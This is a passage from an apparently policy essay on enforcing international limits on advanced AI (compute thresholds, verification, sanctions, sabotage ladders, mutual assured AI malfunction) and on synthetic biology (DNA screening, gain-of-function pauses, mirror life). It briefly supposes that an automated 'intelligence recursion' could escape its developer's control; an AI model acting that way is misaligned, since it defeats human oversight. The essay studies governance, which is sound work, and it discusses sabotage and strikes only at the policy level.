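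Algorithmic progress may be slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over a decade with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for runs of only 10¹⁶ operations. The forecast for a handful of chips may therefore be too pessimistic, though 10¹⁶ operations is far below anything a treaty would cover. The same study attributes most of the gain it measured to a single change, the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If a similar change happened again, a limit that had worked well for several years could lose much of its value at once.

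Computing used after training is another gap. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, which some drafts limit separately. They can also let it work longer on each question, which can add abilities without new training, so a limit on training doesn't cover it. Limiting this kind of computing would mean monitoring the everyday use of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more invasive, which is why they want to stop training before anyone produces a model that is dangerous to run.

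Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Rahman finds that this weakens any rule based on the size of a single cluster, and recommends tracking chips, auditing finances, encouraging whistleblowers and limiting both the memory and the speed of unregistered clusters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, agree that detection becomes harder but argue that export controls remain relevant. Spreading out a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so it should weaken a good chip registry less than it weakens satellite monitoring.

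A state can steal the weights of a trained model instead of training its own. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A compute limit can therefore delay the first appearance of a dangerous model, but preventing its spread requires security at the data centre.

Compute is still the most practical thing to limit, because a large training run needs chips and electricity that inspectors can detect before the model exists. Daley accepts compute as a warning sign for the near term, but expects that verifiers will have to keep changing what they monitor.

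### What monitoring gives away

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a laboratory organises its research. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, but AI makes it worse by helping analysts extract secrets from data that looked harmless. For example, a series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The monitored state also has to worry about what a future AI system could find in records it hands over today.

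Even one of the less intrusive methods, Kimpson and colleagues' power meter, might reveal something about how a laboratory trains its models. The meter detects a training run by the rhythm of its power use, which varies with the size of the model, the type of hardware and the way the operator divides the work.

In the test-ban debate, doubts about compliance led to demands for access, which revived the fear of spying. Daley expects AI to speed up this vicious circle. Better analysis reduces doubts about compliance, but it also makes states more afraid of spying, so they restrict the data they provide, which creates more doubt.

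His remedy, which he calls filterability, extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control to the whole monitoring system. The system should separate the compliance result from all other information, and the monitored state should be able to check that it does. For example, a developer might use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that a run stayed below 10²⁴ operations without disclosing its code or data. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Filterability also can't stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they learn elsewhere.

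A system that reveals only its result works best when the result is reassuring. If it reports a violation or an inconclusive result, the other government will want to see the evidence, and the accused state may have to reveal more just when trust is lowest. Daley's proposed system would let inspectors request limited access in such cases. He also wants the two countries to test the methods together before they negotiate, so that both know how much each method detects and how much information it leaks. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for a nuclear test ban, and he thinks that would be too slow for AI.

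Baker, who studied nuclear inspections, is more optimistic. He argues that secrecy would be manageable if engineers first developed secure ways to inspect chips, since even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He also recommends starting with a limited system, because the strongest nuclear inspections grew out of weaker ones. The nuclear comparison is more convincing for counting chips than for checking training logs, because a detailed log could help a rival improve its own models, while the location of a missile base doesn't help it design missiles.

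## Sanctions and force against a state that builds anyway

If inspectors found a forbidden training run, governments would probably try to stop it with economic sanctions before using force, as they usually have with nuclear programmes. In Miller's account of the nuclear cases, threats deter states that depend heavily on the country making the threat, believe it will follow through and expect relief if they comply. The countries closest to building artificial superintelligence (ASI) meet these conditions less well than other countries do.

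### Four possible targets

Sanctions are fairly well suited to a small state that hosts data centres, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. It imports its chips, and its foreign tenants could move elsewhere if it lost access to new chips. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access makes the threat believable, and the state can comply cheaply by turning away forbidden customers. The Emirates also belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chip supplies, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, so it could lose a valuable membership. The main danger is that a strong patron protects the state, as China has protected North Korea.

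A private laboratory is even easier to stop if its own government wants to stop it. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would require every member to punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for revealing nuclear secrets. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and they quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. Travel bans and asset freezes could seriously hurt such a small group. Job offers might also work. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. But if the government protects the laboratory, foreign sanctions have to change the government's mind.

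China needs foreign chips, but the United States already withholds many of them, so it has less left to threaten to withhold. American policy on chip sales also reversed twice in 2025, which makes new threats harder to believe. A promise to lift the controls is even less credible, because American officials say they intend to stay ahead of China in AI. China can reasonably expect the controls to continue even if it accepts a limit on training. It can also veto any sanctions in the UN Security Council.

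The United States also has a Security Council veto, and it runs much of the financial system that other countries would need to use to sanction it. Banks everywhere obey American sanctions because they need dollars. The United States depends on Taiwanese chip factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, but the governments that control these depend on American protection, so a threat from any one of them to cut off supplies would be hard to believe.

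Both countries also have the most to gain from going ahead, because they lead the field and could finish first. Sanctions look far more useful if the two agree. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by both could bring nearly every other state into an agreement and sanction those that resisted. That seems plausible, since few countries could do without trade with either. Their argument does not settle what would happen if one of the two broke the agreement.

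### Minerals for chips

China has shown that a country can put economic pressure on the United States. In August 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics and infrared optics. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals, antimony and some very hard industrial materials to the United States. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says many saw the ban as retaliation for American chip controls. China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.*

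In April 2025, after Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, among other things. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) thinks China's countermeasures may have helped push Washington into talks in early May. The licensing requirement also delayed deliveries to other countries, although it was widely seen as aimed at the United States.

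That October China went further and claimed control over foreign products if its rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reports that Trump threatened a 100% import duty and a ban on exports of critical software. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year and eased its ban on sales to the United States. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) says the United States reportedly agreed in return to delay its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended American export restrictions to foreign subsidiaries half-owned by blacklisted companies.

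China seems to have won a limited concession. The United States delayed one rule, but Trump said it would still not sell China Nvidia's latest chips.

China extended both suspensions, which were due to end in November 2026, by about two months. The pause on the October 2025 rules now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The trade truce expires the same day. The ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States stays suspended until 27 January, though exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military. The day after China announced the second extension, Washington said it planned a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, so the suspensions could easily lapse.

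This pressure will weaken as other countries build refineries, but Tom's Hardware reports that those refineries are probably years from producing much. Both governments have learned to trade one restriction for another. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that negotiating over export controls in trade deals endangers the controls' credibility. A country caught violating an AI treaty could similarly use its control of minerals to escape the penalty.

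### What the Netherlands can threaten

Some researchers hope that middle powers, countries well behind the United States and China in AI, could restrain both of them. The Netherlands seems best placed to do so because the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. An article from Bond University argues that the United States doesn't control the most important lever over AI and that the Dutch have lost billions of dollars in sales by following US policy.

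Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this idea in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former American and Dutch officials. He asked them about the 2022–24 talks over ASML's older machines, which China was still buying in large numbers. The Dutch restricted the most advanced of these in June 2023. That October the United States claimed authority over sales of some less advanced ones, and in 2024 the Dutch adopted matching controls. None of the former American officials said they had held back for fear of Dutch retaliation. Those with regrets mostly wished they had pushed harder.

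ASML gives the Dutch so little leverage because it depends on the United States. It builds the light source for its best machines in San Diego and uses technology licensed by the US Department of Energy. American rules can also apply to foreign goods made with American technology. Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if the leading power can't easily replace what the middle power supplies, would lose more from a cutoff than the middle power would, and couldn't quickly force the middle power to give in. The Netherlands meets only the first condition. His evidence comes from a few interviews about one negotiation between allied governments, but it is more direct than the evidence in most writing on Dutch power.

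Several middle powers acting together would be harder to ignore than one. Besides the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, they could include Germany, which makes the mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines. Under one proposed agreement, middle powers would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing their AI services. If an outsider's research became more dangerous, the members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among them. The hope is that once one superpower joined, the other would face isolation and follow.

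The agreement would take effect when its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada easily meet the economic threshold, but they have only about 9% of the world's population. They would need India, or several other large countries, to reach 20%.

The United States could weaken the coalition by threatening or rewarding members one at a time. The coalition could set heavy penalties for leaving, but that might discourage countries from joining. Some middle powers are already moving closer to the United States. The Netherlands, for example, joined Pax Silica even though it disagrees with American legislation on sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*.

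Forethought, a research group, instead advises middle powers to take advantage of the United States' need for their help to beat China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that they gain enough bargaining power to avoid subordination, but without cutting valuable partnerships. Either strategy might win a country a better place in the AI economy. But a country whose influence comes from helping the United States win can't easily use that influence to make it stop.

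### From frozen assets to air strikes

The draft treaties differ in how far they would go against a violator. Andrea Miotti, writing in Persuasion in June 2026, suggests that members use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who try to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues describe a longer ladder:

1. Members withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside the agreement.
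2. If a state or company works towards ASI anyway, they restrict its trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
3. If that fails, they sabotage the project with cyberattacks or seize its chips.
4. As a last resort, they destroy the hardware by military force.

A member that breaks the rules may also have to accept extra monitoring or give up some of its chips. In an emergency, any member with credible evidence could go straight to sabotage or force. It would have to limit civilian harm, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

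Most treaties don't state such threats explicitly. Scher and colleagues do because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written rule can limit when states use force. They also expect that some leaders will wrongly believe ASI would benefit them, so warnings about the danger won't be enough. They think states that understood the danger would consider attacking even without an agreement, and that the agreement gives them other options to try first.

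The agreement's limits on force are weaker than they look. Its council would judge whether an attack was justified, but MIRI says the council decides by unanimous consent, so the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against itself. The legal argument for force is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

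The precedents for using force are mixed. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran kept building more. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 for obstructing inspectors, although Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes, and the inspectors then stayed out for four years. After the strikes on Iran in 2025, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. Force probably delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but in both countries it also left other governments much less able to see what was going on.

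### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI even if no treaty told them to. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later defended the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

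1. A state that alone had ASI could dominate every other state, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust it not to.
3. The likeliest way to get so far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems.
4. Rivals can disrupt such a project, because it needs huge data centres that are hard to put underground, and most AI companies have poor security.
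5. A state that expects sabotage will therefore avoid such a project, or negotiate.

Sabotage could begin with secret interference in a training run and escalate to missile strikes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the power supply among the possible targets. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an intelligence recursion might escape its developer's control, so even allies would have reason to object.

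In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead to dominate, because China is only months behind the United States and might be able to steal whatever American companies build. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If Hendrycks and Khoja are wrong, rivals have much less reason to attack.

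Wildeford and Delaney also point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research would be a clear red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. That is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to try. Automation may also arrive gradually, with people supervising a little less each year, so even this red line could be hard to see.

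Deterrence also fails if a rival can't find the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is a bigger problem than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit, because developers might spread training over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project would be slow and expensive, and that a state that protected its project while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Protection could also make a crisis more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

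A strike could start a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy review that allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to ASI itself, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would reduce it. They are probably right that an unregulated race would tempt states to attack. Still, they compare MAIM with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

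Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose ASI is worth 10 to a state and it loses 1 if its attempt fails. Sabotage would then need about a 91% chance of success to make stopping the better choice. If the attackers could raise the loss from failure to 10, a chance of just over 50% would be enough, but punishment that severe would bring the two sides much closer to war.

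Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones, and having to protect its data centres would slow it down. This claim is more modest and more convincing than the claim that MAIM prevents ASI.

### Two years to hurt, one year to build

Suppose sanctions take two years to hurt a country badly, and the country can build a forbidden system in one. Even if other governments imposed sanctions as soon as the project began, the serious harm would come a year after the system was finished. Two years may be optimistic, since Libya gave up its weapons programmes more than a decade after UN sanctions began.

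A threat made in advance could still work, because a government thinks about future losses before it starts. But it may expect that ASI would make it too powerful to punish, in which case sanctions would hurt it only if the project failed. Let *q* be the chance that the project succeeds. With the symbols used earlier for nuclear sanctions, the state holds back if

[*p*(1 − *q*) − *r*] × *C* > *q* × *B*.

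Here *B* is the value of the system, *C* is the damage from sanctions, *p* is the chance of sanctions if the state goes ahead, and *r* is the chance if it complies. With the same numbers as before (5, 10, 0.9 and 0.1) and an 80% chance of success, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 4, so the state goes ahead. If sanctions hurt it whether or not it succeeded, the left side would be 8 and it would hold back. In this example, sanctions that success would cancel deter a state only if it puts its chance of success below about 57%.

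Governments therefore need to make the system slower to build, or the response faster, before anyone breaks the agreement. The building time depends most on the number of chips in the country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a violator might build ASI quickly if existing chips stay in use. They think building it might take a decade or more if the world dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They would still leave the chips in use so that people could keep using today's AI, and would rely on inspections and a firm response to violations.

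Under the proposal's short timetable, an accused member would have to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's demand. But because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could delay an inspection longer than a violator needs. A safer rule would start penalties automatically unless the members agreed to stop them, much as UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 despite Russian and Chinese objections.

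The penalties also have to take effect within months. Stopping sales of ASML's chipmaking machines would be too slow, because it would reduce the supply of future chips but leave existing ones running. Cutting off rented computing power would work at once, but only against a developer that rented it from a country willing to cooperate. Against a state with enough chips of its own, the only quick measures considered here are seizure, sabotage and military action. For the United States and China, limiting how many chips each can use without the other's inspectors present is a much safer form of enforcement than any of these.

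A state might also leave the agreement legally. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that time, the other members could make sure the departing state didn't keep the means to build ASI. In the example, the state needs exactly a year to build it, so the other members would have to start removing chips or shutting down data centres almost immediately. MIRI expects the United States and China to begin by tracking their own chips and giving each other notice of large training runs, and to negotiate binding limits only later. That order also suits enforcement, because members can remove chips within a few months only if they already know where the chips are.

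## Which limits on synthetic biology could work

Governments can begin to limit AI by tracking chips, because so few companies make them. Synthetic biology as a whole has no comparable input. People also want to limit at least four different activities within it: research that may make pathogens more dangerous, the sale of made-to-order DNA, work towards mirror life, and the training of AI models on biological data. A limit that works for one may be useless for another.

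| Activity | Who would have to comply | How visible it is | Legitimate use lost | Instrument that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk pathogen research | Dozens of maximum-containment laboratories and many more at the level below | Fairly visible, since funders read proposals and scientists publish | Some research on vaccines and on which natural viruses are dangerous | Conditions on grants, and national licences for private laboratories |
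| Made-to-order DNA | More than 700 providers, plus makers of DNA-printing machines | Visible to the seller of each order or machine | Almost none if checks are quick | A screening law that foreign sellers must meet to reach its market |
| Mirror life | A small research community | Visible for now, because the field is small and open | Mirror cells as drug factories; mirror molecules could stay legal | A ban on funding, then national laws and a treaty |
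| Biological AI models | Developers of hundreds of models | Hard to see, since many models need few chips | Faster design of drugs and enzymes, if the limit is broad | Controlled access to the riskiest data and models |

### Pauses by scientists and funders

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as the dangers began to seem smaller than feared. By 1978 researchers had bacteria producing human insulin, so the pause doesn't seem to have delayed useful work for long.

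The Asilomar pause worked among scientists who published their results and depended on public money. The conference organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme expanded during the same years.

Influenza researchers tried something similar in January 2012, after two laboratories had altered bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. They announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. The American funding pause of 2014–2017 had more force because a government imposed it, but it stopped only 21 projects at first, and the NIH then exempted ten of them. Under the review process that replaced the pause, officials had approved two influenza projects by early 2019.

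Whether this was worth doing depends on a number that nobody knows. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Eleven projects stopped for three years make 33 laboratory-years, if each project had its own laboratory. At the lower estimate, and with a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the pause saved an expected

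33 × 1/10,000 × 10 million = 33,000 lives.

Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the two bird flu laboratories, calculated a risk many orders of magnitude lower, which would make the expected benefit close to zero. The calculation also assumes that nobody did the same work elsewhere.

In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and told officials to plan for research without federal money too. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that research without federal money makes up about 25% of the work on human pathogens in the United States. A funding rule therefore misses that share and nearly all research abroad. It is still the best tool available for most of this work, because reviewers can refuse an experiment before it starts. Licensing privately funded laboratories would close the domestic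 gap. Compliance with an international agreement would be much harder to check, since an inspector might have to read a laboratory's plans for defending against an attack.

### Checking orders for DNA

In synthesis screening, the provider compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. It then fills the order, delays it to ask questions, or refuses it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the most promising point to intervene because an order shows both what somebody wants and who wants it. Having both pieces of information partly solves the problem of distinguishability, because a sequence from a dangerous virus may be ordinary in an order from a vaccine laboratory but alarming in one from a customer who can't explain it.

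Most screening so far has been voluntary, and as late as 2024 no country legally required it, according to *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) recounts that large companies formed a consortium and agreed on common checks after a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting in 2006. But a company that skips these checks can sell faster and more cheaply. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues for binding rules. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* notes that providers pay for screening while the whole of society benefits, which is the same free-rider problem that the Montreal Protocol had to solve.

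The United States took the largest step so far on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
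- verify their customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against their university. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

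*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes biosecurity specialists who welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT regretted that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that many older machines could remain in use because the policy encourages trade-ins but doesn't require them. She also noted that people can modify organisms without ordering DNA. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

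Other governments have done less.

| Jurisdiction | Rule in late 2026 | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Required, in stages until October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding |
| European Union | Proposed regulation, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| New Zealand | Proposed law, stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Private providers |
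| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | All providers and users |
| China and India | No national policy | Nobody, though large Chinese companies such as BGI say they screen |

Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt its regulation in 2027. In October 2026 a committee of the Austrian parliament was still debating the proposal, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that under British guidance, providers should verify every customer and request updated details every 18 months, but a company that ignores the guidance breaks no law. None of these jurisdictions yet requires screening of every order. Legal scholars argue in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) that members of the convention already have a duty to require this, though nobody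 can enforce that duty.

### Using the American market

A single country can spread screening abroad by requiring it of any company that sells to its customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30–40% of worldwide purchases. They think an American rule could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign companies would have to screen to keep those customers.

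Whether a company complies depends on how much it would lose. Suppose that it makes a profit *m* on each dollar of sales, sells a share *s* of its output to buyers covered by the rule, and would spend a fraction *c* of its sales on screening everyone. Screening pays if

*s* × *m* > *c*.

With a profit of 20% and a screening cost of 2%, the company will screen if covered buyers account for more than a tenth of its sales. If it sells 5% of its output to American grantees, it would give up those customers rather than screen. If the rule covered all American buyers, and they bought 15% of its output, it would screen. Covering more American buyers would therefore also lead more foreign companies to screen.

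The condition has to apply to all of a company's orders, or the company could screen only the American ones. The November policy doesn't do this. NTI observes that the policy "encourages" screening of every order but cannot enforce this, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, technologists and former White House officials call for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies give up little by supporting a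 rule that would not apply to them, but several large DNA companies that would have to comply also want a law.

Opponents of regulation have a reasonable worry that the law will protect large companies from small ones, since they can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that uniform standards can help prevent this. They also cite a British analysis in which each pound spent on screening brought about £3.50 in security benefits. Such a ratio depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody can measure, so it may be more useful to ask how small the benefit could be before screening stopped being worthwhile. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, put the world market for synthetic DNA at $5.95 billion in 2026. If screening cost 2% of that,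 or $119 million a year, and an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion, screening would pay for itself by preventing

$119 million ÷ $10 trillion ≈ 1 pandemic in 84,000 years.

Screening could miss quite a lot and still pass this test. Few other limits on dangerous technology cost so little relative to the harm they might prevent.

The harder problem is getting all providers to screen. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of the more than 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify. More DNA is checked than this figure suggests, since the largest companies screen and others may do so without announcing it. But many small providers sell only to local customers and would lose nothing if they were shut out of the American market. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers said their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those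 countries have rules on it. Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting such companies on basic checks with cheap or subsidised tools, and warn that demanding standards might discourage them from screening at all. The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with payments for much the same reason.

Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030 (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). That would still leave about 140 companies that don't screen.

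China matters most, with about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. ChinaTalk wants the US to put screening on the agenda of its AI talks with China, because the topic is narrow and neither country has strong reasons to oppose it. Screening should also be much easier to verify than most limits in biology. An authorised tester can check a company by placing orders, much as NIST plans to do with American suppliers. This reveals almost nothing about the country's defences, so the trade-off between transparency and security that has defeated so many inspections hardly arises.

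### Banning something nobody has built

Many of the molecules of life exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make many of the opposite forms, and some of these mirror molecules could be good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life, meaning organisms made entirely of such molecules, does not exist.

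In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They feared that these bacteria could get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and would mostly escape the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. According to the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several members of the group had earlier treated mirror organisms as a long-term goal. The group estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

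Researchers then met in Paris and Manchester in 2025. KZ24 News's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports a further conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026 and a warning that year from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. Participants in this debate have signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that mirror life should not be created unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

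The proposed limits go from voluntary to binding:

- Funders would refuse to pay for work aimed at a mirror organism.
- Suppliers would check orders for unusual mirror-image ingredients.
- AI developers would stop their models from helping with such work.
- Governments would pass laws and negotiate a treaty.

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the U.S. government to start on legislation and treaties now, alongside quicker measures, because laws and treaties take so long. It treats medical countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

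The case for a ban is that it would require few sacrifices today and might be impossible later. No company sells mirror organisms, and no army has plans for them. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the success of the scientists' pause to five conditions. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money depended on the work, few people were involved, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own projects. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the warning, had been one of four leaders of a large American project on mirror cells. These conditions plausibly made restraint easier, but a single case can't show that all five were necessary. It is also too early to call the pause a success, since nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now anyway.

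Sceptics can point out that nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. Such an organism would find fewer nutrients it could use. British government advisers were also uncertain about the danger in *Mirror life* (2025), their published notes of a roundtable. According to KZ24 News, they noted that mirror molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells. A ban could also give the idea to people who would otherwise never have considered it.

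A more practical objection is that a ban must define what it prohibits. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees that a mirror organism should not be made, but finds that preventing one is harder than this agreement suggests. Much of the research towards a mirror cell is also useful for making mirror molecules. A ban that covered the early stages of this research would stop some drug research, while one that covered only the finished cell would let laboratories get within a step or two of making it.

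A ban on making any mirror cell that can reproduce seems justified even if the warning turns out to be exaggerated, because drug companies can make the molecules they want without such cells. It would be as narrow as the ban on blinding lasers. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't already impose this ban, because it allows any organism that has a peaceful purpose. It is harder to decide how early to stop research that leads to such cells, but that decision can probably wait for some years, provided that funders keep watching the research. RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* observes that governments have yet to set out any policy response.

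### Votes on engineered organisms

The closest precedent for a ban on mirror life is a recommendation against plants engineered to produce sterile seeds, a biotechnology that hardly anyone was using. Critics feared that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. In 2000 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests of the plants. No company has ever sold them, but the recommendation is probably only part of the reason, since Monsanto had already promised in 1999 not to commercialise the technology.

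Campaigners have had less success against gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. In 2016 the convention's members declined to adopt a moratorium, and in 2018 they asked governments to assess each proposed release separately. In October 2025 a proposed moratorium on genetically engineering wild species failed by one vote at the World Conservation Congress in Abu Dhabi. The congress also adopted a policy that lets conservationists consider synthetic biology case by case.

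Gene drives divide people more than mirror life does because their benefit could be enormous. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If a gene drive in mosquitoes prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 60,000 more deaths. None of the votes bound governments, and national decisions have mattered more. In August 2025 Burkina Faso ordered a leading research project on engineered mosquitoes to stop all its work in the country.

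### AI models trained on biology

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Researchers use them to predict protein shapes and design new enzymes and drugs. Zakaria and colleagues distinguish models like AlphaFold, which mainly help people understand existing biology, from models that generate new sequences, which challenge screening more directly.

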